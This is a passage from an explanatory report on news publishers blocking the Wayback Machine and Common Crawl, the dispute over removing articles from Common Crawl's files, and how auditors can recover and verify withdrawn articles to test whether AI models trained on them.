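Some of the rules that Nieman Lab counted block nothing. Each USA Today Co. paper disallows archive.org_bot and ia_archiver-web.archive.org, but Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Deck and Tameez that it doesn't use the second name. They still counted that name because publishers disallow it in the belief that it belongs to the archive. This is a sensible way to count publishers' intentions, but a site that disallowed only this name would be among the 382 even though its rule didn't stop the archive from saving any pages.

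The count leaves out other losses. A publisher can block the archive's crawlers at the server without changing robots.txt. A publisher that disallows all bots by default doesn't need to name the archive's, so a search for particular names would miss it. Counting sites also gives a weekly paper the same weight as a national one that publishes hundreds of articles a day.

The number of captures can also fall for reasons unrelated to publishers. Between January 1 and May 15, 2025, the Wayback Machine collected 1.2 million captures of the homepages of 100 major news sites. Over the next four and a half months it collected 148,628, according to a Nieman Lab report that Gizmodo summarized. The daily average per homepage fell from about 89 captures to about 11. Graham attributed the drop to a breakdown in some of the archive's own projects. Someone comparing the Times's captures from early 2025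 and early 2026 could easily blame the paper for a fall that began at the archive.

A fair estimate of a block's effect would require listing articles that each blocking publisher released before and after its block, and counting how many were captured within about a week of publication. It would also require the same counts for similar publishers that never blocked the archive, to account for breakdowns like the one in 2025. This would be modest work, but nobody seems to have published it.

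### Do AI companies take news from the archive?

Proxy scraping certainly could happen. The evidence that it has happened to news publishers is thin.

People often cite a 2023 Washington Post investigation of C4, a Google dataset of text from 15 million websites that developers used to train Google's T5 and Facebook's LLaMA. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* points out that the Internet Archive was among the sources. But Google did not have to scrape the archive to get that text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that Google made C4 by filtering a single snapshot of Common Crawl, whose crawler had presumably reached some of the archive's pages just as it reached millions of other sites. The archive also hosts much besides news, including scanned books.

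C4 does support one part of the publishers' worry. A crawler that visits an archived article consults the archive's robots.txt file, not the newspaper's. The designer and developer Nick Heer noted in a comment printed in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) that neither AI scrapers nor the Internet Archive apply the original site's rules to the archived copy. So a newspaper could refuse CCBot on its own site and still find its article in Common Crawl, under the archive's address. C4 is public, so a researcher could count its archived news pages and measure how much text reached that corpus this way.

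An outage in May 2023 is also often mentioned. Somebody used 64 virtual machines rented from Amazon to send the archive tens of thousands of requests per second, which took the site down for about an hour. The archive blocked those machines, but the requests resumed and took it down again. The Desk's *Scrapers briefly cause outage at Internet Archive* (2023) reported that the archive first blamed an AI company, then conceded that one overenthusiastic person might have been responsible instead. The outage shows that someone could request the archive's text on an enormous scale in 2023, but it shows very little about news, because the files were machine-read text from scanned documents, not captures of web pages.

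Reddit made the most direct accusation. Its spokesperson told Peters that the company had been "made aware of instances where AI companies violate platform policies" and scrape the Wayback Machine. Reddit named no company and released no evidence with the announcement. The accusation may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and Reddit had a commercial reason to close off access to the archive's copy.

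No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that its own work was taken from the Internet Archive. The Guardian studied its access logs before acting and found only that the Internet Archive visited its site often. This indicates how much of the paper's work was available in the archive, but not whether anyone took it. Deck later said in a radio interview that many publishers had acted preemptively and that none could point to a particular AI company.

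The Internet Archive quotes this interview on its help pages as showing that the publishers' concerns are "unfounded", which goes further than Deck did. Publishers can't easily detect proxy scraping, because a company that copies their articles from the Wayback Machine never contacts their servers and leaves no trace in their logs. The traces would be in the archive's logs. Graham has written that his staff respond to new scraping patterns "as they emerge", so some people evidently try to scrape the archive. The archive could provide better evidence than either side has offered so far by publishing how many attempts it sees, how much scrapers download before it stops them and which news sites they target.

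### The case for blocking and the replies

The publishers' argument doesn't depend on proof that anyone has scraped their articles from the Archive. A newspaper with a paywall earns money because readers can't get the article elsewhere, and a license is worth more to an AI company that has no free source for the same text. An open copy in the Wayback Machine weakens both the paywall and the license. Publishers are also making it harder to scrape their own sites, which gives scrapers more reason to look for copies elsewhere. Thompson's concern extended beyond the biggest developers to "everybody who's building some kind of subsidiary AI", and small companies are less likely to sign a license and harder to sue.

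Waiting for proof also has risks. Once a developer has trained on an article, removing it from the model is difficult, and the publisher may never learn that the article came from an archive. Because such copying is hard to detect, a publisher that acts only on documented cases might never act. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, thought the blocks were terrible but also "rational".

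The archive replies that it already guards against bulk copying. Graham describes a service built for human readers that limits how fast anyone can request pages, uses filters, and monitors traffic with help from vendors such as the internet security company Cloudflare. The archive's terms of use allow only scholarship and research. These measures make copying slower and easier to notice, but a patient scraper might stay under the limits by spreading its requests over many addresses, and terms of use would be unlikely to stop a company willing to ignore robots.txt.

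The Internet Archive has apologized because its protections "sometimes catch real people by mistake". An auditor who opens several hundred captures in an afternoon would look a lot like a bot.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. It argues that archiving is legal under the same US fair use doctrine that allowed Google to copy whole books for a searchable database, and should remain legal however courts rule on AI training. Even if EFF is right, the archive may copy only the pages it can reach, and that wouldn't oblige the Times to let its crawler in.

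EFF's argument is stronger on what the public loses. An archived page is often the only reliable evidence of how a story first appeared. By the archive's own count, Wikipedia links to its copies of over 2.6 million news stories. Publishers' own records can't fully replace these copies. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the Times telling him that the paper had found material in the Wayback Machine that it could no longer find in its own archives.

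Critics of the blocks also object that they won't stop AI training, but publishers are trying to close only one of several routes to their articles, and the existence of the others is no reason to leave it open. The critics are right about training in general, since AI crawlers can go directly to a newspaper's site, and some ignore requests to stay away. *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes this happening at Local News Matters, a news site in the San Francisco Bay Area, before the site found a way to block them.

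A better objection is that blocking the archive's crawler is a poor way to stop scrapers. Scrapers can copy only what the archive shows, and a crawl block leaves earlier captures visible. The Times's block doesn't protect the decades of articles already captured, and it prevents the archive from keeping even a closed copy of future ones. Hiding articles from the public and from the API, as The Guardian did, protects both old and new text. If the archive keeps collecting the hidden articles, that approach gives the publisher most of what it wants, and the record loses much less.

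### What an auditor loses

Suppose the ferry newspaper blocked the archive's crawlers in 2025, published a second article in March 2026, rewrote it in April and deleted it in June. There may then be no independent dated copy of either version. The newspaper may have both in its publishing system, but if it is asking an AI company for money, the company can reasonably question a record that only the newspaper controls.

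Blocking also affects researchers who estimate the age of web pages from when the Internet Archive first indexed them, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. Someone who tried this with a 2026 corpus would find no date for many news articles. Worse, an article might have a misleadingly late date if the archive first reached it after the publisher lifted its block.

Newspapers change articles more often than readers notice. In 2016 the Times revised an article about Senator Bernie Sanders so heavily after publication that its tone went from praise to skepticism, and a blogger proved it with captures from the Wayback Machine. The Times now blocks the archive's crawler, so if it made a similar revision today, a model might have been trained on the first version while the public could read only the second. An extraction test that compared the model's output with the second version could then miss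 a match with the first.

AI companies can still get the text of articles that the archive is blocked from saving. OpenAI's scrapers have permission to visit The Wall Street Journal, and The Atlantic admits bots from companies that have licensing deals with it. Other companies may scrape without permission. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has used undeclared crawlers to get around robots.txt, according to Deck. Alphonse Hardel of Reuters conceded to Digiday, in *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, that "we don't have resources to monitor everything around the wall." For some articles published since the blocks began, the AI developer being audited may therefore hold the only dated copy outside the newspaper.

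## What happens when publishers withdraw text from Common Crawl?

A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of AI training has more reason to worry about Common Crawl than about the Wayback Machine. The Wayback Machine shows people one page at a time, while Common Crawl lets a developer download a whole crawl. If the ferry article was in the April 2024 crawl, an auditor needs to show only that a company used that crawl and that its filters let the article through, not that the company went looking for it.

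Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the dataset as a sample of the web that generally includes only a randomly selected part of any site. The latest crawl, which Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) dates to November 6–19, holds 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains. That is an average of about 64 pages per domain, though large sites get far more.

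The copies can include the full text of paywalled articles. Many news sites send the whole article to every visitor, then run code in the browser that hides it from non-subscribers. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes Alex Reisner of The Atlantic explaining that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code. Common Crawl denies going "behind paywalls", and its crawler doesn't log in anywhere, but AI developers who use the copies still get articles that newspapers meant to sell.

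### How much of a model came from Common Crawl

The best-documented case is GPT-3, from 2020. *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on the model, reports that 60% of the tokens used in training came from filtered Common Crawl text, a figure The New York Times later cited in its lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI had 410 billion tokens of this text but trained on only 300 billion tokens in total, about 180 billion of them from Common Crawl. GPT-3 was therefore trained on only about 44% of the filtered Common Crawl text, so an article that an auditor could find in OpenAI's filtered files had a slightly less than even chance of being used in training.

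Meta took 67% of the training mix for its first LLaMA model, in 2023, directly from Common Crawl and another 15% from C4, a dataset Google made from one of Common Crawl's crawls.

The developers of Olmo 3, Beam and JoyAI-LLM Flash, models from 2025 and 2026, say they used Common Crawl. Reisner listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have trained models on it. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* adds DeepSeek-V3 and Anthropic's Claude, but doesn't identify the research behind its list or specify which version of Claude.

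No leading closed developer seems to have published a figure like GPT-3's 60% for a current model. Common Crawl's share is probably lower now, since OpenAI and Anthropic run their own large crawlers and also train on licensed text and text generated by other models. An auditor can reasonably assume that a large 2026 model was trained on some text from Common Crawl, but not that it was trained on any particular crawl.

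### The removal dispute

In July 2023, The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove the Times articles it had already collected. That November, a Times spokesperson, Charlie Stadtlander, told Business Insider that the paper was "pleased that Common Crawl complied". In its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in December, the Times said there were at least 16 million unique records from its sites in Common Crawl.

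The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders in Denmark, asked Common Crawl to remove content in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's attorney said the removal was about half complete. Other publishers who kept asking were told that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete, according to PPC Land's summary of Reisner's reporting.

In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received. It said many users of its data didn't know about these requests. The registry covers requests not to be crawled and doesn't record what happened to older pages.

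On November 4, 2025, The Atlantic published Reisner's investigation. He had found large quantities of articles in the archives from the Times, the Danish publishers and others that had asked for removal. He had also checked when Common Crawl's storage system recorded changes to its files, and none of the content files appeared to have been modified since 2016. Common Crawl has added new files almost every month since then, so he presumably meant that it hadn't altered any files after releasing them.

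The two findings support each other. The articles Reisner found might have been in the half that Common Crawl had not yet removed, but removing the other half would have changed the files' modification times. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, did not answer when Reisner asked where the percentages came from. They may have been the share of addresses hidden from the search tool, which would make them accurate, but not in the sense publishers would have understood.

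Skrenta (2025) replied in *Setting the Record Straight* on the day the article appeared. He called the accusation of lying to publishers false and wrote that nobody at Common Crawl had described removal as "instantaneous or complete". He did not dispute that the articles were still in the files, which he said Common Crawl cannot edit after publication "without breaking their integrity".

That same day BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy foundation, announced that Common Crawl was removing two million Dutch news articles at its request. BREIN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) instead states that Common Crawl had made the articles "inaccessible", which fits Skrenta's account better. BREIN also reports that Common Crawl promised to respect robots.txt from now on, which is odd because Skrenta wrote that it had done so for more than a decade. A researcher could use the robots.txt files stored with each crawl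 to check whether Common Crawl had captured pages that were disallowed at the time.

The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for US publishers, wrote to Skrenta on April 29, 2026. In the letter, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), it said some of its members had requested removal more than two and a half years earlier "to no avail". The Alliance asked for prompt removal, terms of use that prohibit AI training without permission, and a clear warning on the registry, which it said had no notice telling developers not to use the listed publishers' text. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers had joined the effort, including CNN, NBC and USA Today.

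The Alliance also questioned Common Crawl's independence. By its count, companies and people close to the AI industry or to data brokers gave over 60% of Common Crawl's donations in 2024. Skrenta had described AI companies' donations as a small fraction of what the archive needs to operate. The two descriptions use different totals (donations and operating needs), and neither shows that a donor influenced a removal.

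Digital Content Next, whose members include the Associated Press, the Times and Bloomberg, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026. Its lawyers demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting and sharing its members' protected articles and remove those already in its datasets. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes the lawyers' complaint that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then explained much later that technical costs prevented it from doing so. The lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. A court hearing that claim would have to establish what Common Crawl had done with the files, which no publisher has been able to find out by asking.

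Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026), addressed to users that week, mentioned the registry and work on standards for expressing publishers' preferences, but not the removal of old pages.

Neither letter seems to have led to a lawsuit against Common Crawl by early December 2026. In November, the Times and three other newspapers sued Brave over scraped articles, accusing it of selling them to AI companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*). Common Crawl has kept publishing new crawls.

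### Why the files stay as they are

According to Skrenta, when Common Crawl accepts a removal request, it filters the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools and indexes. The WARC files that already contain the articles stay online unchanged.

Records can be deleted from these files, although Skrenta told Reisner that nobody can do so because the format is meant to be "immutable". A WARC file is a sequence of records, and a programmer could copy the file without one of them. Every later record would then start at a different position, so Common Crawl would also have to correct its index. Alternatively, the programmer could overwrite the record with filler of the same length, which would leave the other positions unchanged. As the Alliance pointed out, Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any page at any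 time.

The amount of work involved is a better argument against removal. Each file is nearly a gigabyte, and Common Crawl would have to replace the whole file to take out one page. A single publisher's pages may also be spread across many files. *Guidance on Making HTTPS Range Requests to Common Crawl* (Aziz, 2025), a question on the organization's user forum about retrieving 20 to 50 million records, describes them as scattered across all 90,000 files of the data. Removing a publisher as large as the Times could mean rewriting much of a crawl, and there are more than a hundred crawls. The ferry newspaper's request would take far less work. If the paper had 40 pages in a crawl, Common Crawl would have to replace at most 40 files.

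Changing the files would also cause problems for researchers, who expect others to be able to download the same crawl data and repeat their published work. The National Archives' *Removing content* explains that the UK's government web archive, which also uses WARC files, can remove a whole page but not alter a passage within one. The guidance does not specify whether removing a page destroys the stored copy or only hides it.

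Publishers have good reason to want their articles deleted, not just hidden from the index. A developer who downloads an old crawl today still gets the articles, and probably won't notice that the search tool no longer lists them. But deleting them now would also remove the public's best evidence that developers who downloaded the crawls earlier ever had the text, and the letters don't address this.

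### What an empty search result means

Someone who looks up a hidden address in Common Crawl's search tool sees "no captures". Reisner got this result for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 through 2022, although most of those crawls contain articles from the site. He found more than 1,000 other domains with the same false result in several crawls. At least one publisher used the tool to check on its request and concluded that its articles were gone.

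Skrenta's defense was that the tool is for searching efficiently and doesn't confirm whether a page has been removed. He wrote that a "no captures" result "reflects how indices are generated, not what is stored internally". Auditors should take him at his word and not rely on the index alone to show that a page was absent from a crawl.

The index errs only by omitting pages that Common Crawl has. When a page is listed, that is good evidence that Common Crawl has it, and anyone can confirm this by downloading the record. Missing entries are least reliable as evidence for the news publishers whose articles are in dispute. A study that used today's index to estimate how much Times text developers could get from earlier crawls would report almost none.

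The registry helps identify doubtful cases. The companies behind the best-known publications on Reisner's list had all sent Common Crawl legal requests, so an auditor should give an empty result little weight if the publisher is in the registry. The News/Media Alliance's entry alone covers more than 900 news websites. For a site that has never asked for removal, an empty result more likely means the crawler missed the page or the auditor typed a slightly different form of the address.

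Looking up the newspaper's other pages helps, as it does with gaps in the Wayback Machine. If the index lists nothing from a newspaper that allowed the crawler at the time, Common Crawl may have hidden the whole domain.

To settle the question, the auditor has to search the crawl's files directly instead of relying on the index. Common Crawl publishes a list of each crawl's WARC files separately from the index, as the announcement of the June 2026 crawl shows (Foppiano, 2026), so anyone can find and search every file. Downloading a crawl the size of August 2026's would take nearly nine days at one gigabit per second, but the plain-text versions are much smaller, and someone working in Amazon's cloud, where the files are stored, could avoid most of the transfer. If the search finds the ferry article, the auditor has its text and capture date. The article was absent from that crawl if the search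 finds nothing and the files haven't changed since their release.

This puts auditors in a better position than they have with the Wayback Machine, where they can't see hidden captures without the Internet Archive's help. The advantage lasts only as long as Common Crawl keeps its files unchanged.

### Copies that a removal request doesn't reach

Even if Common Crawl deleted every disputed article, the text would remain in corpora that other people have made from its crawls. Reisner counted more than 50 of these. Developers and researchers have downloaded them tens of millions of times from Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and datasets) and elsewhere.

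The crawl behind C4 dates from April 2019. Google published the software for building the corpus, and the Allen Institute later released the finished text for download. Those files are separate from Common Crawl's index, so hiding an address in the index in 2023 did not remove its text from C4. Someone who ran Google's software on the 2019 crawl files today would also recover the hidden articles, unless Common Crawl had changed those files since.

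Hugging Face's FineWeb covers crawls from 2013 onward and gets new releases, so Hugging Face could leave a publisher's articles out of the next one. It also offers a form for people who want their personal information removed. But it doesn't appear to apply Common Crawl's registry automatically to text it has already released. A publisher that wants its articles out of FineWeb has to ask Hugging Face as well, and then ask the maintainer of each of the other corpora. No maintainer can recall copies that developers have already downloaded.

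BREIN's experience in the Netherlands shows that such requests can work against a small developer. It first got a large Dutch training dataset, which included millions of lines from news articles, taken offline. In January 2025 it got the makers of GEITje-7B, a Dutch language model trained on that dataset, to withdraw the model. BREIN had to act against the dataset and the model separately, and it needed to know what the model had been trained on, which it could not easily have learned about a closed model.

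Common Crawl has also kept a copy of parts of its archive on Hugging Face since April 2026, as it explains in a guide for users. If it removes a page from its main storage, it will have to remove any copy on Hugging Face too.

An auditor can use the derived corpora to get around the hidden index. FineWeb gives each document's address, the date of the crawl and the name of the WARC file it came from. If the ferry article is in FineWeb, the auditor can read the extracted text there, then download that one file to find the original capture, without searching the other 99,999 files. If the article isn't in FineWeb, Hugging Face's filters may have rejected it, so its absence is weak evidence that the crawl missed it.

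### A model whose training text is public

Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute releases the training text of its OLMo models. Its search tool, OLMoTrace, shows which passages in a model's answer also appear word for word in that text. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues described the tool in *OLMoTrace* (2025) and applied it to the 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train the largest OLMo 2 model, including the smaller sets used in the later stages of training.

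Reading through that much text for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index prepared in advance. This index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. All the occurrences of a given phrase are next to each other in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings.

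The tool runs such a search from each token in the model's answer and finds the longest passage starting there that occurs anywhere in the training text. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones, begin or end mid-word, or run past the end of a sentence.

Many of the remaining matches are stock phrases that occur in thousands of documents. To find the more distinctive ones, the tool estimates how likely each passage would be if its tokens appeared independently of one another. For a passage of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the estimate is

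p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ),

where p(t) is the token's share of the training text. Long passages and passages with rare words get the lowest values. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring passages, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole conversation. For answers averaging 458 tokens, it kept about 23 passages and took about four and a half seconds.

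If an OLMo model wrote a sentence from the ferry article, the tool could show the sentence and a training document that contained it. The tool looks for exact matches, so it gives no false positives about whether the words are in the corpus. This is also its main limit, because the match would break if the model changed "awarded" to "gave", and a full paraphrase would probably produce no useful match.

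A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the sentence from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the results as causal. The same sentence may be in many documents, and a model can produce a common sentence without having memorized it.

The same kind of index lets anyone search the training text directly, so an editor who already has the wording of the ferry article can look for a distinctive sentence without waiting for the model to repeat it. If several distinctive sentences have no match anywhere in the complete corpus, the model was almost certainly not trained on that version of the article. This is very hard to establish for other models. The editor should try more than one sentence, because the extraction software may have altered punctuation or dropped a paragraph.

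None of this works on a closed model, because the index has to be built from the training text, which outsiders don't have. Someone could compare its answers with OLMo's training text or C4, and would probably find matches, since these corpora overlap with whatever the developer took from the web. But a match would show only that the words were available online. A commercial chatbot may also search the web while it answers, so it could quote the ferry article from a page it had just opened, even if the article was never in its training text.

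A closed developer could build the same index over its own corpus, despite the corpus's size, and let a newspaper check a few sentences without releasing the rest. No leading closed developer seems to offer such a search, so outsiders who want to know whether a closed developer's model was trained on the article have to test the model itself.

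## How much withdrawn text can outsiders still recover, and can they trust the copies?

An editor who no longer has the ferry article's exact wording needs to recover it from an archive before searching a corpus or testing a model. The best available measurement suggests that the Wayback Machine has about half of the ordinary web pages from the past decade that have since disappeared, but the share for any one newspaper could be nearly everything or nothing.

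### How many missing pages the Wayback Machine has

In October and November 2023, the Pew Research Center, a US research organization, checked whether 999,989 random pages from Common Crawl's crawls of 2013 to 2023 were still online. The sample included about 91,000 pages from each year. A quarter of all the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023 (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024, *When Online Content Disappears*).

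The researchers counted a page as gone only if its domain no longer worked or its server returned one of nine error codes. A page with a working address counted as online even if it showed only a notice that the article was unavailable, or if its owner had completely rewritten it. DSHR, a blog about digital preservation, calls such rewriting content drift. An auditor needs the old wording in both cases, so a quarter is a low estimate of how much text has been withdrawn.

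DSHR also noted that Pew hadn't reported looking for the missing pages in web archives. Alam and Graham (2025) did this with Pew's lists in *Lost, But Preserved*. Sawood Alam leads research at the Wayback Machine, so the archive was measuring its own coverage. The lists contained 5.4 million addresses, because Pew had also collected them from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia's references. Of all these addresses, 26% were dead, including 16% that the Wayback Machine had captured.

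People disagree about what that 16% is a share of, partly because of *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Alam's April 2026 Internet Archive post on the results. Its opening summary says the archive rescued "roughly 15% of those otherwise dead pages", which would mean it had missed most of them. But the post's detailed figures show that the 16% is a share of all the addresses. The archive had 72% of the full list, made up of 56% that were still online and 16% that were dead. If it had only 16% of the dead ones, the total would be about 60%.

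The difference is large. Suppose an auditor starts with 1,000 pages, of which 250 have gone from the live web:

| Reading of "16%" | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of all 1,000 pages (correct) | 160 | 90 |
| 16% of the 250 missing pages | 40 | 210 |

Pew's report contains an unrelated figure of 16%, which is the share of pages that had disappeared from sites that were still working. Anyone who sees the number should check which of the two figures it is.

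Even the correct reading somewhat overstates recovery for ordinary web pages. In Pew's general sample of about a million pages, Alam found that 27% were dead and that the archive had copies of just under half of those, or 13% of the sample. For pages from 2013, it had only 38% of the dead ones.

The Wayback Machine had almost all the missing pages from the last three years of Pew's sample, but Alam warns that this is because it has imported recent captures from Common Crawl, which is also where Pew drew its sample. A page from 2022 that Common Crawl never visited is probably less likely to be in the archive, and nobody seems to have measured how much less likely.

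Two other results in the post show how strongly the recovery rate depends on where the list of pages comes from.

| Pages checked | Where the list came from | Dead | Dead but in the Wayback Machine | Share of dead pages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, all 5.4 million | Common Crawl and Wikipedia | 26% | 16% | 62% |
| Pew, general pages | Common Crawl | 27% | 13% | 48% |
| 88,000 links in New York Times articles from 2013 | Articles already in the Wayback Machine | 40% | 38% | 95% |
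| 27.3 million pages, Old Dominion University | The Wayback Machine's own index | 65% | 65% | 100% |

The 100% figure was guaranteed, because every page on that list was already in the archive. The 95% figure has a milder form of the same problem, because the archive is more likely to have a page if it also has an article that links to it.

Alam relied on the codes that servers returned and didn't read the pages, so some of the recovered copies may be cookie notices or error messages that a server delivered as normal pages. But he checked only the Wayback Machine, and other archives may hold copies he missed. A program called MemGator searches many archives at once. Alam and Graham used it to look up the Smithsonian Institution's homepage and found about 5,800 captures in ten other collections, in addition to the Wayback Machine's 13,263. A ferry article in a local paper would have far fewer,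 but the search takes only a moment.

### Why the average says little about one newspaper

If the 250 missing pages came from 25 newspapers, ten from each, the archive could have 160 of them by holding every page from 16 newspapers and none from the other nine. The average recovery rate would be 64%, but an editor at one of the nine would recover nothing. Real coverage is less uneven than this, but exclusions and crawl blocks make it more uneven because they often apply to a publisher's whole site.

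The Pew sample also ends in 2023, before several hundred news sites tried to keep the archive's crawlers out. Neither study gives a recovery rate for news articles from any period. Pew sampled 500,000 pages from 2,063 news sites, but it checked the links from those pages to other sites, not whether the articles survived. It is unclear whether Alam counted captures that the archive hides from the public. If he did, some of the 160 recovered pages would be available only to the archive's staff.

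An auditor should therefore check how many of the particular publisher's articles the Wayback Machine has. The editor could list a few hundred of the newspaper's articles from early 2024, perhaps from old newsletters or a printed edition, and look up each one. If the archive has none of them, searching it for more would be a waste of time.

Common Crawl may still have pages that the Wayback Machine lacks. Pew took its general pages from Common Crawl, and about 140 in every 1,000 were dead and missing from the Wayback Machine. If Common Crawl still has its files unchanged, all 140 are recoverable, though hidden index entries could make some hard to find.

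### How a recovered copy can differ from the developer's

Suppose the Wayback Machine captured the ferry article on March 4 and March 20, 2024, and an AI company's crawler collected it on March 10. If the two captures have the same wording, the company very likely got that wording too. If they differ, the editor can't tell which version the company has, and there may have been a third version in between.

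Newspapers don't always announce such edits. The New York Times replaced a passage about people choosing death as a way out of debt but kept the article's original date, according to Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024).

Two crawlers can also receive different text from the same page on the same day. A site may send the full article to one and a subscription offer to the other, or serve different editions to visitors from different countries. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, requested the homepages of 2,877 reputable news sites, first under a neutral name and then as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. About a quarter of the sites appeared to block the second request. An archive could therefore hold an article from one of these sites that ClaudeBot never received.

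Text is also harder to recover from pages that run scripts, because it may arrive in a separate data file after the page has loaded. If the archive's crawler misses that file, the capture lacks the text. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022) reports that captures of Twitter's redesigned pages were hard to display for this reason.

An archived page can also combine pieces from different dates. The Wayback Machine stores a page's main file, images and scripts separately, and assembles them when someone opens the capture. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, describe a National Public Radio page whose logo was captured three minutes after the rest. The gap can be years. A news article's wording is usually in the main file, so the capture's date applies to it, but a table or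 correction that a script loads may come from another day.

Developers' text-extraction software adds further differences, so an editor preparing a test should choose sentences from the article's body that appear in every available capture.

### Can someone change an archived copy?

All these differences can arise without any intent to mislead. Deliberate changes are rarer but possible. In *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner found that some Wayback Machine captures accidentally loaded material from the live web. Someone who acquired an expired domain that a capture loaded material from could change what visitors to that capture saw.

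In *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (2025), Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues tested whether site owners could deliberately change what archived captures of their own pages display. They built websites, had eight archives capture them, and managed to change what the captures displayed at seven, including the Wayback Machine. They could also recognize the crawlers of all eight archives well enough to send them different content from what ordinary readers got.

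The stored capture stays the same, as TU Braunschweig's *Memories at risk* (2025) explains, but code inside it fetches new material when someone opens the page. The site owner has to put that code there before the archive captures the page, so a newspaper couldn't use this method on ordinary articles captured years ago. An auditor who suspects this method can read the capture's underlying code instead of relying on what the browser displays. When the study appeared, Perma.cc, an archive run by Harvard's library, had made repairs, and the Internet Archive was discussing the problem with the researchers.

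Sending a false page to a crawler matters less to someone auditing training data than to a historian. If a newspaper sent Common Crawl's crawler a different ferry article from the one readers saw, the capture would not show what readers saw, but it would still show what developers downloaded from Common Crawl.

To confirm that a capture hasn't changed since the archive made it, outsiders normally compute a digest of the file, then compute it again later and compare the two. Aturban and colleagues tried this on 16,627 captures from 17 archives, opening each one 39 times over 442 days. More than 88% produced at least two different digests, and about one in six of those produced a new digest every time.

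The digests covered images, scripts and the archives' own banners as well as the text, so small changes in how an archive assembled a page were enough to alter them. The article's words were probably much more stable, and the result isn't evidence of widespread tampering. But a changed digest can't show tampering, and the public generally can't get the original WARC files to check instead, except from Common Crawl.

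### The archive.today case

Archive.today, which has an anonymous operator and no connection to the Internet Archive, removes scripts from the pages it saves. It was the only service where Kirchner and colleagues could not change a capture afterward. Within months of their study, however, Wikipedia's editors found that captures there had been changed, apparently by the operator.

In January 2026, archive.today added code to one of its pages that made visitors' browsers flood a small blog with requests. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that Wikipedia's editors opened a discussion on February 7 about whether to keep linking to the service, which the English edition had used almost 700,000 times. On February 18, evidence emerged that someone had edited archived pages, replacing an alias of the service's operator with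 the name of the blog's owner. Two days later, the editors decided to remove the links and eventually to block new ones. The French Wikipedia also blocked the service.

The main objection was that archive.today has the only surviving copy of many sources. One editor also questioned whether the operator would tamper with captures more widely, since the only known case arose from a personal dispute. Nobody seems to have shown that the operator changed the text of news articles. But an operator who has altered some captures could alter others, and outsiders have no original files to compare them with.

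If the editor found the ferry article only on archive.today, they could search Common Crawl or a public training corpus for a distinctive sentence from that copy. A match would independently confirm the wording. Without one, the copy would be weak evidence in a dispute with an AI company.

### What courts require

US courts often accept Wayback Machine captures, but many want a witness or a sworn statement to vouch for them. Higginbotham (2022) explained why in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring*, an appeals court ruling about an online auction. A company had bid $177,500 for a housing module, then refused to pay. It argued that the auction's terms limited its liability to 20% of the bid, and offered an archived web page as evidence of those terms. The trial judge accepted the page without any testimony about it, treating the Wayback Machine as a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question.

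The appeals court reversed the decision, holding that a private internet archive did not meet that standard, although other appeals courts had allowed archived pages when someone with personal knowledge of the archive testified to its reliability. Courts still differ in what they require. According to the State Bar of Michigan, one federal court in that state itself looked up the parties' old web pages in the Wayback Machine, while other courts require a sworn statement.

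The Internet Archive provides such statements for captures that the public can open. eDiscovery Today's *Motion to Strike Trial* (2023) reports a case in which the judge refused one side's request to throw out the archive's statement. The statement described how the Wayback Machine collects and displays pages and confirmed that the attached screenshots were authentic.

The ferry newspaper could probably get a capture admitted as evidence of what the article contained in March 2024 with just a sworn statement. An AI company could still argue that the capture displayed something other than the original text, but matching captures from two archives would make that argument much harder.

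### What an old robots.txt file shows

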